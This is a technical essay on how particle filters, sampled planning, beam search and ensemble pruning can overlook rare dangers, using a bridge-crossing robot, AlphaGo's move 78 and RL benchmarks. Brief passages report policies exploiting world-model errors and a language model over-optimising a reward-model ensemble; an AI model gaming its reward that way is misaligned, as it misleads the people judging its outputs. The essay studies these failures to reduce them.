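Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, proposed giving dangerous states more particles than their probability alone would justify. Their example is a space shuttle. An engine failure is very unlikely, but failing to track the possibility could cost the mission. Their filter draws particles in proportion to

r(x) · P(x | data),

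where r(x) is the risk of state x. It is a special case of fitting an approximation to the decision that depends on it.

The risk function measures how much worse the robot would do if it lost track of the state. To calculate it, Thrun and colleagues solve a simplified planning problem in which the robot tracks its state either well or poorly, with a small chance of switching between the two. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost when it tracks well, and takes a mixture of random actions and the worst possible action when it tracks poorly. The risk of a state is the difference between the expected costs in the two cases. A state where every action leads to the same disaster, such as the unavoidable asteroid strike, therefore gets few extra particles.

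The filter needs only two changes. It draws its initial particles in proportion to risk times prior, and its weighting step uses

[r(xₜ) / r(xₜ₋₁)] · P(observation | xₜ).

Dividing by the previous state's risk removes the advantage the particle already received. Without the division, the advantage of a particle that stayed in a state with a risk of 10 would grow tenfold at every step.

Suppose the cracked bridge has a credence of 0.0001 and a risk of 10,000, while the sound bridge has a credence of 0.9999 and a risk of 1. Credence times risk is then almost the same for both, so about 500 of 1,000 particles represent the cracked bridge. These shares are no longer probabilities, and a robot that treated them as probabilities would put the chance of a collapse at 50% and never carry a heavy load.

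To recover the probabilities, the robot has to divide each particle's weight by its risk. The 500 cracked particles then count for 0.05 in total and the 500 sound ones for 500, which gives a credence of 0.0001 again. This matches the result of exact updating, but the robot now has 500 cracked particles to use in working out what would happen on the bridge, whereas a standard filter would usually have none.

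### A care-home robot and a rover

Thrun and colleagues tested the filter with data from Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a care home in Oakmont, Pennsylvania. Pearl was not allowed to cross certain boundaries around a crowded dining room, where it could have hurt people. Its sensors could detect obstacles only at a height of 34 cm. In each test, the robot's location changed abruptly, and the filter had to work out the new one.

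| Average over 20 repeats | Standard filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings to recover at site A | 120 | 89.3 |
| Sensor readings to recover at site B | 301 | 203 |
| Sensor readings to recover at site C | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| Safety violations | 96.1 | 57.4 |

A violation means that a simple planner acting on the robot's most likely position would have crossed a boundary. The new filter reduced violations by 40% with almost no extra computation. It also recovered faster at all three sites, although the error ranges overlap at site C. All three sites were in the high-risk area, where this filter concentrates its particles. Thrun and colleagues give no recovery times for safe areas, where it has fewer particles and might be slower. They also don't describe dividing out the risk before picking the most likely position. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a bias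 towards assuming the robot is near danger rather than from better tracking.

The other test used a simulation of Hyperion, a planetary rover. At step 17 one wheel jams against a rock, and the rover frees it by reversing. At step 30 a gear on another wheel breaks permanently. The two faults produce very similar sensor readings. The standard filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, though Dearden and colleagues, who describe the same test, call the remaining problem a slight lag. With fewer particles, its most likely state was always "normal". The risk-sensitive filter had almost no error with 1,000 or more particles, and it identified both faults with as few as 100.

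That is a large saving, but Thrun and colleagues caution that they used simulated data and tuned the loss function by hand. The filter therefore benefited from people who already knew which faults were important.

Dearden and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a risk function. One particle can stand for a group of similar faults, such as a stuck wheel anywhere on the left side, and the filter splits the group only once the group contains enough particles. Such grouping would have kept the hundred cracked-bridge variants from disappearing one by one. In a simulation of a six-wheeled rover, this filter came closer to the true probabilities than a standard one when both had few particles.

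### Planning over sampled futures

Sampling causes the same problem when a robot plans ahead. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm of the same name for planning when the agent can't observe the full state, a problem known as a POMDP. The algorithm draws K scenarios, each made up of a starting state sampled from the agent's current beliefs and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. It then searches for the plan that does best on average across these scenarios, penalizing complicated plans to avoid fitting the sample too closely.

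Sampling scenarios saves a great deal of computation. With 3 actions and 18 possible observations per step, a full search five steps ahead has 54⁵ branches, or about 459 million. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT needs at most 3⁵ × 500, or 121,500. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can work well even on some very large problems, although in the worst case the number needed grows exponentially.

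But 500 scenarios miss a one-in-a-thousand hazard about 61% of the time. The planner then gives the hazard no weight, however high the penalty. Replanning can make this worse. If the robot waits at the bridge and draws 500 new scenarios every second, it may set off as soon as one set contains no collapse. The chance that at least one of the first three sets contains no collapse is 94%.

Sampling more scenarios reduces a planner's error only slowly. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) points out that the error of sampling-based planners shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. Rao-Blackwellised methods reduce the error by sampling only part of the hidden state and calculating the rest exactly.

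### Drawing dangerous scenarios on purpose

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adapted DESPOT to draw scenarios by their importance. The planner weights each scenario's result by p/q, where p is the scenario's natural probability and q is the probability of drawing it. A scenario drawn at sixty times its natural probability therefore counts one sixtieth as much, which keeps the average correct.

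For a fixed plan, the best sampling probability for a state is proportional to its natural probability multiplied by

√(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state onwards. States with very good, very bad or very unpredictable outcomes all get more samples.

In one test, a tiger is behind the left of two doors with probability 0.99 and behind the right one with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger earns 10 points. Opening the door with the tiger loses 100 points if it is the left door and 10,000 if it is the right. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and is correct 85% of the time. In training runs, the square root above was about 5 when the tiger was on the left and 756 when it was on the right. Multiplying these values by the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 gives about 5.1 and 7.6, so the planner should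 sample the right-hand tiger about 60% of the time.

With importance sampling, the planner was close to optimal at 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT had not reached that level with 500. The gap probably arises after the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the right then falls from 1% to about 0.18%, and the chance that 500 scenarios all miss it rises from less than 1% to 41%. Opening the right-hand door is still too risky at that probability, because the expected loss is about 18 and the gain is 10.

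Luo and colleagues compared the planners on five tasks. The table shows average total reward with the version of importance sampling that rescales the weights to sum to 1.

| Task | Ordinary DESPOT | With importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind the unlikely door | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Mine detection | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rock samples | 18.37 | 18.68 |
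| Pocman (a maze with ghosts) | 317.90 | 326.92 |

The rock task has no rare disaster, and the small difference in its results is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues also prove that their planner keeps a performance guarantee like DESPOT's, but the guarantee doesn't show that importance sampling helps, because its error terms grow with the largest possible value of p/q, which is smallest when the planner samples at natural probabilities. The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from the experiments.

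They also tested the planner on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians, with 100 scenarios per decision. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then suddenly turned towards a garage. Ordinary DESPOT had drawn almost no scenarios in which the pedestrian turned, so the vehicle sped up and then had to make an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed, then slowed down and let the pedestrian pass.

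One staged scene is weak evidence, so they also ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. Collisions were nearly four times rarer with importance sampling, and travel times were similar. A designer who sees a robot taking too many risks might first try raising the penalty for a collision. Here that hardly reduced the collision rate, probably because the penalty has no effect on a plan when none of the sampled scenarios contains a collision.

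Importance sampling still depends on knowing where the danger is. For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues studied earlier near-collisions and chose three causes to sample more often: pedestrians who change direction, brakes that fail several times in a row, and people who walk straight into the vehicle. For the other tasks, they learned the sampling probabilities from 50,000 offline runs of ordinary DESPOT. A hazard that occurs in one run in a million has a 95% chance of never appearing in those runs, so it would probably get no boost from the learned probabilities.

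### Judging a plan by its worst samples

Two 2026 papers change how the planner scores its samples but not how it draws them. Both use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes (the worst tenth when α = 0.1).

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies this to what the agent may come to believe at the next step. On two standard tasks, its planners reduced a tail-risk score by between 17% and 51%. That score was estimated from five sampled futures at each step, so the "worst tenth" was the worst of the five. A future with a probability of 1% appears among five samples about 5% of the time, so the score usually misses disasters that rare. A companion paper, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), uses a simplified model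 to derive upper and lower limits on the full model's tail risk, which could help a designer judge how much danger a simplification hides.

The later method, in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about its current state. It scores each action by the worst tenth of the particles. In one test task, a chase, each step in either of two dangerous areas earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner does not penalize entering them. With one widely used planner, the new scoring reduced time in these areas from 4.03 steps per episode to 0.04.

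In another task, the robot has to push an object past an obstacle. Collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per episode, but the robot reached the goal in 33% of episodes, down from 64%. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α and expect intermediate values to reduce progress less.

The penalties in these tests had probabilities of 10% to 20%, so they weren't rare. Focusing on rarer dangers requires a smaller α, and the number of particles needed for the method's guarantee grows with (1/α)². Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 would require about 10,000 times as many particles. The tests used 200, which is already fewer than the guarantee requires at 0.1. The scoring also helps only if at least one particle contains the danger. If a hazard has a probability of 0.001, all 200 particles miss it about 82% of the time, and the worst tenth of them then looks as safe as the rest.

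## What does beam search miss?

Where sampling leaves futures out by chance, beam search ranks them by a score and always deletes the lowest. It builds futures one event at a time:

1. It extends every partial future it holds by each event that could come next.
2. It scores the extended futures, for example by their probability so far.
3. It keeps the B futures with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
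4. It repeats these steps until the futures are as long as the planner needs.

B is the beam width. If ten different events can happen at each step, there are ten billion possible futures of ten steps, but a beam search of width four scores only 370 partial ones. Beam search uses the same fixed-count rule, but applies it at every step, before the endings of the futures are known.

### A danger with an unlikely beginning

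Suppose the delivery robot predicts what might happen if it carries a heavy load across a bridge, looking three steps ahead with a beam of two. The crossing starts in calm air with probability 0.5, in gusty air with probability 0.4, or with a bolt shearing off with probability 0.1. In calm or gusty air, the load is equally likely to stay put or slide. Either way, the robot then arrives safely in one of four equally likely minutes. If the bolt shears, a girder drops with probability 0.9, and if the girder drops, the bridge always collapses.

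| Step | Likeliest partial futures | Branch with the sheared bolt | Kept by a beam of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm 0.50, gusty 0.40 | Bolt shears 0.10 | Calm, gusty |
| 2 | Calm and load stays 0.25, calm and load slides 0.25 | Girder drops 0.09 | Both calm futures |
| 3 | Eight safe arrivals in calm air, 0.0625 each | Bridge collapses 0.09 | Two safe arrivals |

The beam ends with two safe arrivals, so the robot estimates the risk as zero when it is 9%. The collapse is the most likely complete future, because the probability of a safe crossing is split among many versions. But the search deleted it at the first step, when only a bolt had sheared. The robot therefore bases its forecast on two futures with a total probability of only 0.125. It gets no warning of this unless a designer makes the search add up the probability it deletes.

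### The agent's options and the world's replies

Some branches in a planning tree are actions the agent could take, and others are possible outcomes of those actions or an opponent's possible replies. The safety risk of pruning a branch depends on which kind it is.

An agent picks the best of its own actions, so removing one from the search can only lower the value it finds. If the ferry is worth 8 to a robot and the bridge is worth 5, a search that drops the ferry leaves the robot with 5 instead of 8, though its estimate for the bridge is still correct.

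Removing a reply can make a dangerous action look safe, whereas removing one of the agent's own options loses value. A cautious planner rates an action by the worst reply to it, so removing a reply can raise the rating but never lower it. If the planner drops the reply in which the bolt shears, worth −10,000, the bridge's rating rises to 5. If the planner averages over replies instead, the rating rises whenever the missing reply is worse than the average of the others.

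Losing an option can also be dangerous if it was the only way out, such as reversing off a sagging bridge. But the remaining options then all get low ratings, which the robot can treat as a reason to ask for help. When a reply is missing instead, the ratings stay high, so they give the robot no such reason to ask.

### Pruning that cannot change the answer

Some pruning is provably harmless, such as the alpha-beta pruning that chess programs have used for decades. Suppose a player knows that one move is worth at least 5 to her, whatever her opponent does. She then considers a second move, and the first reply she examines limits her to 2. Her opponent could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 2, and she can reject it without examining the other replies.

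The search returns exactly the same value as an exhaustive search. In the best case, with ten moves per position and six moves of lookahead, it evaluates 1,999 final positions instead of a million. Its result still depends on those evaluations being right.

Beam search is a form of forward pruning, which skips branches that look unpromising, for example because players rarely choose them. Forward pruning does this without proof that the skipped branches couldn't have changed the result.

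A worst-case agent can apply the idea behind alpha-beta pruning to its world models. As soon as a plan scores lower under one retained model than another plan does in its worst case, the agent can reject the first plan without checking the other models. This saves computation without reducing protection, as long as the agent keeps all the models for judging the next plan. An averaging agent benefits less, because it can stop early only when the outcomes it hasn't examined couldn't change its choice.

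### A learned prior as a gradual cut-off

Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, too many to examine equally. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, used one neural network (the policy network) to give each move a prior probability and another (the value network) to estimate the chance of winning. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) gives the search rule, called PUCT, that AlphaGo shares with its successors. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

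Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, P(a) is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of those visits that tried a, and c is a constant.

An unvisited move has N(a) = 0, so its bonus is c · P(a) · √N. Suppose its prior is 0.0001, c is 1, and the search initially rates it 0.1 below the best move. The bonus closes that gap after about a million visits, when √N reaches 1,000. With a prior ten times smaller, this would take about a hundred times as many visits. If the first visit doesn't change the move's rating, the second comes after about four million visits in total, and the tenth after about a hundred million.

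PUCT never deletes a move, so with unlimited time the search would try them all. With limited time, a low prior has much the same effect as a cut-off. The effect is stronger for an opponent's replies, which lie deeper in the tree, because N counts only the visits that reach the position where the opponent replies. An older rule, UCT, has no such bias. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that UCT doesn't use a prior to guide exploration. In its usual form, UCT tries every move once before repeating any, so in Go it needs about 62,500 positions just to cover one move and one reply.

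### Move 78

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his running account of the match, that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game. Commentators called Lee's move 78 brilliant and AlphaGo's move 79 a mistake, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

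Google put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, attributed that estimate to the program itself. With such a low prior, the search had probably visited the move rarely or never before Lee played it, though neither account gives the number of visits.

If so, the search had missed a reply, which is the dangerous kind of error. But that can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo made its mistake after move 78 had been played. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying the value network's output was still around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". Either the search was still missing Lee's strongest follow-up moves, or the value network misjudged the positions the search did reach,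 or both.

DeepMind's researchers did not settle the question publicly. Aja Huang, a member of the team, discussed the game in a June 2016 talk. The forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* reproduces the text of his slide, which listed two explanations, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, meaning the answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weak value network, trained on too few similar positions. Huang reported that the latest version answered move 78 correctly, apparently because of further training. That doesn't show which explanation was right, since more training could have improved both the priors and the values. Maddison also found it hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

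David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, described a mixture of the two on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Lee played a sequence that AlphaGo hadn't predicted, and it led to a position that the program couldn't evaluate properly. Before the match, the team had seen such "delusions" in about one game in five, so Silver had predicted a 4–1 result. The delusions could last for tens of moves. The team had a good estimate of how often the program would fail, but didn't know which positions would cause it to.

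A low prior doesn't always keep a move out of the search. AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which helped it win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Maddison explained that the search can override the policy network's human-like move probabilities when it finds a better move. Under the rule, an unlikely move needs fewer visits to be tried when its estimated value is close to the best move's. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, about ten thousand visits are enough.

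The prior was also the wrong measure for a contest, because the policy network learned to imitate human experts. It estimated how often people play such a move, not how much damage the move would do. A strong opponent looks for the most damaging reply, however rarely others choose it. When the robot crosses a bridge, it has no opponent looking for its blind spots, so a probability learned from past crossings is more trustworthy.

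### When the scorer rejects every correct path

Beam search now also helps language models with mathematics. The model writes several versions of the next step, a second model called a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search continues only the best. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with repeated sampling, which writes the same number of complete solutions independently and prunes none of them. (This is a different team from Yu, Wu and Block, who studied best-of-N sampling.)

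The experiments used two models that are weak by current standards, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The search generated eight continuations for each partial solution it kept. One verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

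Beam search was ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but behind on both sets of problems when each produced 32. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
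| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no such problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find out why searches guided by the outcome verifier failed, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 11% to 23% of the failures, the model had at some step written no valid partial solution. In the other 77% to 89%, it had written at least one, but the search had discarded all the valid ones.

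Generating up to 256 candidates for the first step gave more problems a valid candidate, but the verifier's success at picking one barely improved and sometimes fell. A beam of 16 narrowed the gap without closing it. The verifier failed most often at steps where few candidates were valid.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains that a beam of width w loses every valid path when at least w invalid candidates outscore the best valid one. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is valid, but also that several invalid ones have inflated scores, much as in the optimizer's curse. The risk also compounds with depth, so a search that keeps a valid path 95% of the time at each step has only a 21% chance of still having one after 30 steps.

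Better verifiers help beam search. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), with a beam of four and twelve continuations per path, a verifier trained with a new method beat an outcome verifier by 4.9% on both test sets, while one older method did much worse. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) finds that standard training penalises paths that don't inspire high confidence early on, which hurts when correct paths are rare. It instead trains the verifier to estimate what share of the total probability of success passes through each partial solution.

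In all of these experiments, the search was discarding the model's own options, so a bad cut lost a correct answer rather than hiding a danger. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a planner would overlook a disaster. But a forecast could fail in the same way, because a scorer can reject every branch of one kind, most easily when such branches are rare, and giving it more candidates may not help.

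This problem could be worse for an agent that writes its plans in ordinary language, because a single step can combine an action with its outcome, as in "carry the crate across, and the bridge holds." A verifier that scores plans by their chance of success would rank this step above one in which the bridge breaks. The search would then discard the second step as a bad plan, and the agent would lose the warning that the bridge might break.

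### Making room for unlikely dangers

The simplest remedy is a wider beam. If the search ranks futures by probability, a beam of 1/p always keeps a future whose total probability is p. At any step, at most 1/p partial futures can be at least that likely, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For the 9% collapse, this guarantees that a beam of 11 is wide enough, although 5 also works. A beam of three or four keeps the sheared bolt at the first step but drops the falling girder at the second. Guaranteeing that the search keeps a danger with probability 0.0001 takes a beam of 10,000, and the computation grows in proportion. The guarantee doesn't apply to a search that ranks futures by a learned score.

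Fast checks can offset some of the extra computation that a wider beam needs. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) proposes running a fast rule-based check on each reasoning step before the compute-heavy verifier scores it. By its calculation, a check that rejects half of the candidates lets the search consider twice as many with about the same computation. This pruning loses no correct answers if the check removes only steps that really break a rule.

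A diversity requirement stops similar futures from filling the beam. If the robot reserves one place for each kind of opening event, a beam of three is enough to find the collapse. But the search then drops likelier futures, such as the second calm one (probability 0.25), to keep the falling girder (0.09). Someone also has to choose the groups, and grouping futures by arrival time would not have kept the sheared bolt in the beam.

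Random selection adds variety without groups. Yu and colleagues chose which paths to keep at random, giving higher-scoring paths better odds, and the search kept a valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. For the robot, randomly drawing two of the three opening events according to their probabilities would keep the bolt about 27% of the time, so the planner would still miss the danger in most runs, as sampling methods do.

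Looking ahead helps when a branch becomes dangerous only later. Yu and colleagues also completed each partial solution once and judged it by the verifier's score for the completed version, which improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This takes more computation because the search must complete every candidate, including those it then drops. A single completion of the sheared-bolt branch would show the collapse 90% of the time.

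That information doesn't help if the search still ranks branches by probability alone, so a designer could reserve one place in the beam for the branch with the highest product of probability and estimated loss. In the bridge example, the robot would keep the calm branch and the branch with the sheared bolt. Reserving one of two places halves the space for ordinary futures, but in a beam of 100 it would use only 1% of the places. If the loss estimates are poor, the reserved place may go to an imaginary disaster.

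As with the risk-sensitive particle filter, the robot must still use the true probabilities. The two futures left in its beam are a safe arrival, with probability 0.0625, and a collapse, with probability 0.09. If the robot treated these as the only possibilities, it would put the risk of collapse at 59% instead of 9%.

Search programs can also backtrack, or return to a branch they left earlier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies backtracking as a way to cope with unreliable scores. Backtracking takes extra time and needs some sign that the search has gone wrong, such as a contradiction in mathematics. The robot's beam contained only safe arrivals, so it gave no sign that the program should go back.

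Designers can reduce this risk by pruning actions more heavily than replies. With ten actions and ten replies at each of three steps, the full tree has a million futures. The robot could use a narrow beam to choose a plan and then check all 1,000 sequences of replies to that plan. If the check finds a collapse, the robot has to search for another plan, but the new search can account for the bolt.

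## What is lost when members are removed from an ensemble?

Checking a plan against every reply helps only if the agent's world models predict the dangerous replies. A robot that learns from experience often uses an ensemble of these models. Its designers train several neural networks on the same recorded data, each from a different random starting point. The trained networks are a small sample of the many models that fit the data.

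Designers often drop some members after training, to save computation or because those members predicted badly. If the members have equal weight, dropping two of seven discards 29% of the ensemble's credence.

### Disagreement as a warning

Ensemble members tend to agree about situations that the data cover, but they often disagree elsewhere, because nothing in training made their predictions converge there. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a two-armed slot machine. All their data came from the first arm, which paid out half the time. The members made similar predictions for that arm but disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second.

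An agent can turn this disagreement into caution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u measures the uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

An agent can also heed any single member that predicts harm. If each of N members independently flags a hazard with probability q, the chance that at least one does is

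1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Members | Chance of a warning, q = 0.2 | Chance of a warning, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 7 | 79% | 13% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 87% |

Cutting the ensemble from seven members to five raises the chance of missing the first hazard from 21% to 33%. Few members detect the second hazard, so even seven members give little protection against it.

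The same formula applies to false alarms. If each of a hundred members wrongly flags 2% of safe actions, an agent that rejects any action flagged by at least one member will reject 87% of safe actions.

### Dropping the least accurate members

Designers usually rank members by their error on data held out from training. This data comes from ordinary operation, so the ranking shows little about how well a member predicts a disaster that has never happened.

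Suppose the delivery robot has seven models of its bridge and has only recorded crossings with light loads. Five of the models have an average error of 0.108 on held-out crossings. They predict a 0%, 0%, 1%, 1% and 2% chance of collapse under a heavy load. The other two have slightly larger errors, 0.13 and 0.14, and predict a 30% and 60% chance.

| | All seven members | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|
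| Average error on light crossings | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Average predicted chance of collapse | 13% | 0.8% |
| Highest predicted chance of collapse | 60% | 2% |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.215 | 0.007 |

Dropping the two least accurate members improves the forecasts for light crossings by about 7%, but it removes nearly all of the disagreement that signals danger in heavy crossings. If a heavy delivery earns 10 and λ is 100, the penalty for disagreement falls from 21.5 to 0.7, and the robot drives onto the bridge. A designer who dropped two members at random would have removed this pair in only one case out of 21. A designer who considered potential losses as well as accuracy would have kept both.

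The example assumes that the members that predict trouble under heavy loads are also the least accurate. This could happen if they also predict a little trouble under light loads, where none occurs. But a member that has learned more about how planks bend might predict light crossings more accurately and also predict more trouble on heavy ones, in which case ranking by accuracy would protect the robot. If accuracy is unrelated to predicting trouble, ranking by accuracy protects the robot no better or worse than choosing members at random.

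### Elite members in reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and then practises inside it. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a widely copied method of this kind. The agent practises in short imagined sequences that start from real situations. At each step, MBPO picks a random member of an ensemble of models to predict what happens next, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit any one member's mistakes.

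MBPO trains seven members but uses only the five most accurate on held-out data, called the "elites". Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody had explained this choice, although other researchers had adopted it.

*MOPO* (2020) adapts the method to offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of records. It also keeps the five of seven members with the lowest errors on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each member predicts how variable the next state will be, and the penalty is proportional to the largest standard deviation any member predicts, not to the disagreement between members.

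According to Lu and colleagues, MOPO computes this penalty from all seven members, even though only five generate the imagined experience. A member considered too inaccurate to generate experience can therefore still raise the penalty. Computing the penalty from only the five elite members could only make the agent less cautious, because removing members from a maximum never raises it. If the members' estimates are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the largest of seven is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of five is 1.16.

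*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same maximum but treats low uncertainty as a second goal instead of subtracting the maximum from the reward. It trains a range of policies from bold to cautious and chooses among them according to the situation.

The MOPO paper also tested what happens without the penalty or the ensemble. Two of its four tasks matched the recorded behaviour. The other two used simulated animals that had only been recorded running forwards, and required one to jump and the other to run at an angle. The table shows average total reward.

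| Version | Running | Walking | Jumping (new) | Running at an angle (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO, penalty from disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO, no penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| MBPO (ensemble, no penalty) | 5,598 | 1,022 | 2,971 | 14 |
| MBPO with a single model | 2,247 | 500 | −69 | −720 |

Reducing the ensemble to one model cut the reward by more than half on both familiar tasks. The penalty made no difference on the running task, but it made a large difference on the task of running at an angle, for which the recorded data was a poor guide. The jumping results are less reliable because the version without the penalty varied greatly from run to run.

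These results show that an ensemble and a penalty are useful. Neither MOPO's tests nor those of Lu and colleagues compare keeping the elites with keeping five members at random, so they don't show which is better. A simple experiment could test this by dropping two members under each rule and counting how often the agent overrates a dangerous action.

Lu and colleagues tested how well an ensemble's spread tracks its true errors. For a simulated running animal, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 on records from other policies, but 0.61 on situations chosen by policies that had learned to exploit the model. For a simulated hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both cases. Spread can therefore become a weaker warning of error where a planner exploits the model's mistakes, even before any members are removed.

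### How many members are enough?

Ni and colleagues compared ensembles of 100, 20 and 5 world models. Their agent averages over the members without penalizing uncertainty, but it stops a simulated rollout when the members' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Group of tasks | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
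|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (D4RL) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Locomotion (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Maze | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The smallest ensemble scored 5 to 14 points lower than the largest. Cutting the ensemble to 20 members usually caused most of that loss, and on the robotic-hand tasks five members did slightly better than 20.

Other researchers found that the gains stop much earlier. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a single model did worse than several, but with no clear difference between three, five and seven, so its agent uses three. In *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of language-model policies, adding members beyond eight brought no further gains. When Lu and colleagues let a program tune the number of models along with other settings, the best number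 ranged from 6 to 13, and in eight of twelve tasks it was higher than the seven used by MBPO.

Some of the evidence on overrated actions comes from ensembles of value functions, which estimate an agent's total future reward, rather than ensembles of world models. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used several value functions and took the lowest estimate. Two were too few to correct the overestimates that planning produced. Performance improved as the number increased to about ten, and using twenty made little further difference.

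*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained language models to score well with small groups of reward models, and used a separate "gold" model to judge the real quality of the answers. Performance differed noticeably between three and four members, but usually hardly at all between four and five. When a quarter of the reward models' training labels were wrong, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold as the language model was trained to maximise their average score, but only by about 20% with a penalty for disagreement. Maximising the average had evidently led the model towards answers on which the members disagreed.

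A plateau at five or eight members is weak evidence about safety, because these studies measure average performance. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes hardly changes an average score. If each member has a 2% chance of flagging it, all eight miss it 85% of the time.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured safety directly. The agent learns to swing up a pendulum, or a pole on a moving cart, without exceeding a limit on speed or position. It draws 30 sampled models of the dynamics and accepts a plan only if the plan meets the limit under every one of them. This agent stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model broke it in both tasks. In a test with a real remote-controlled race car, checking only the average also led to worse collisions.

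A guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. The number of samples needed grows as close matches become rarer, following the same rule as for finding a rare state with a particle filter. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but their theorem doesn't cover that smaller number or the neural networks they used for the car.

When the data contradict a sampled model, their method can also keep the model and move its predictions to the nearest edge of the range that the data still allow. A model that was too pessimistic then makes the most pessimistic predictions that are still credible. A version that used this rule had no violations in either simulated task.

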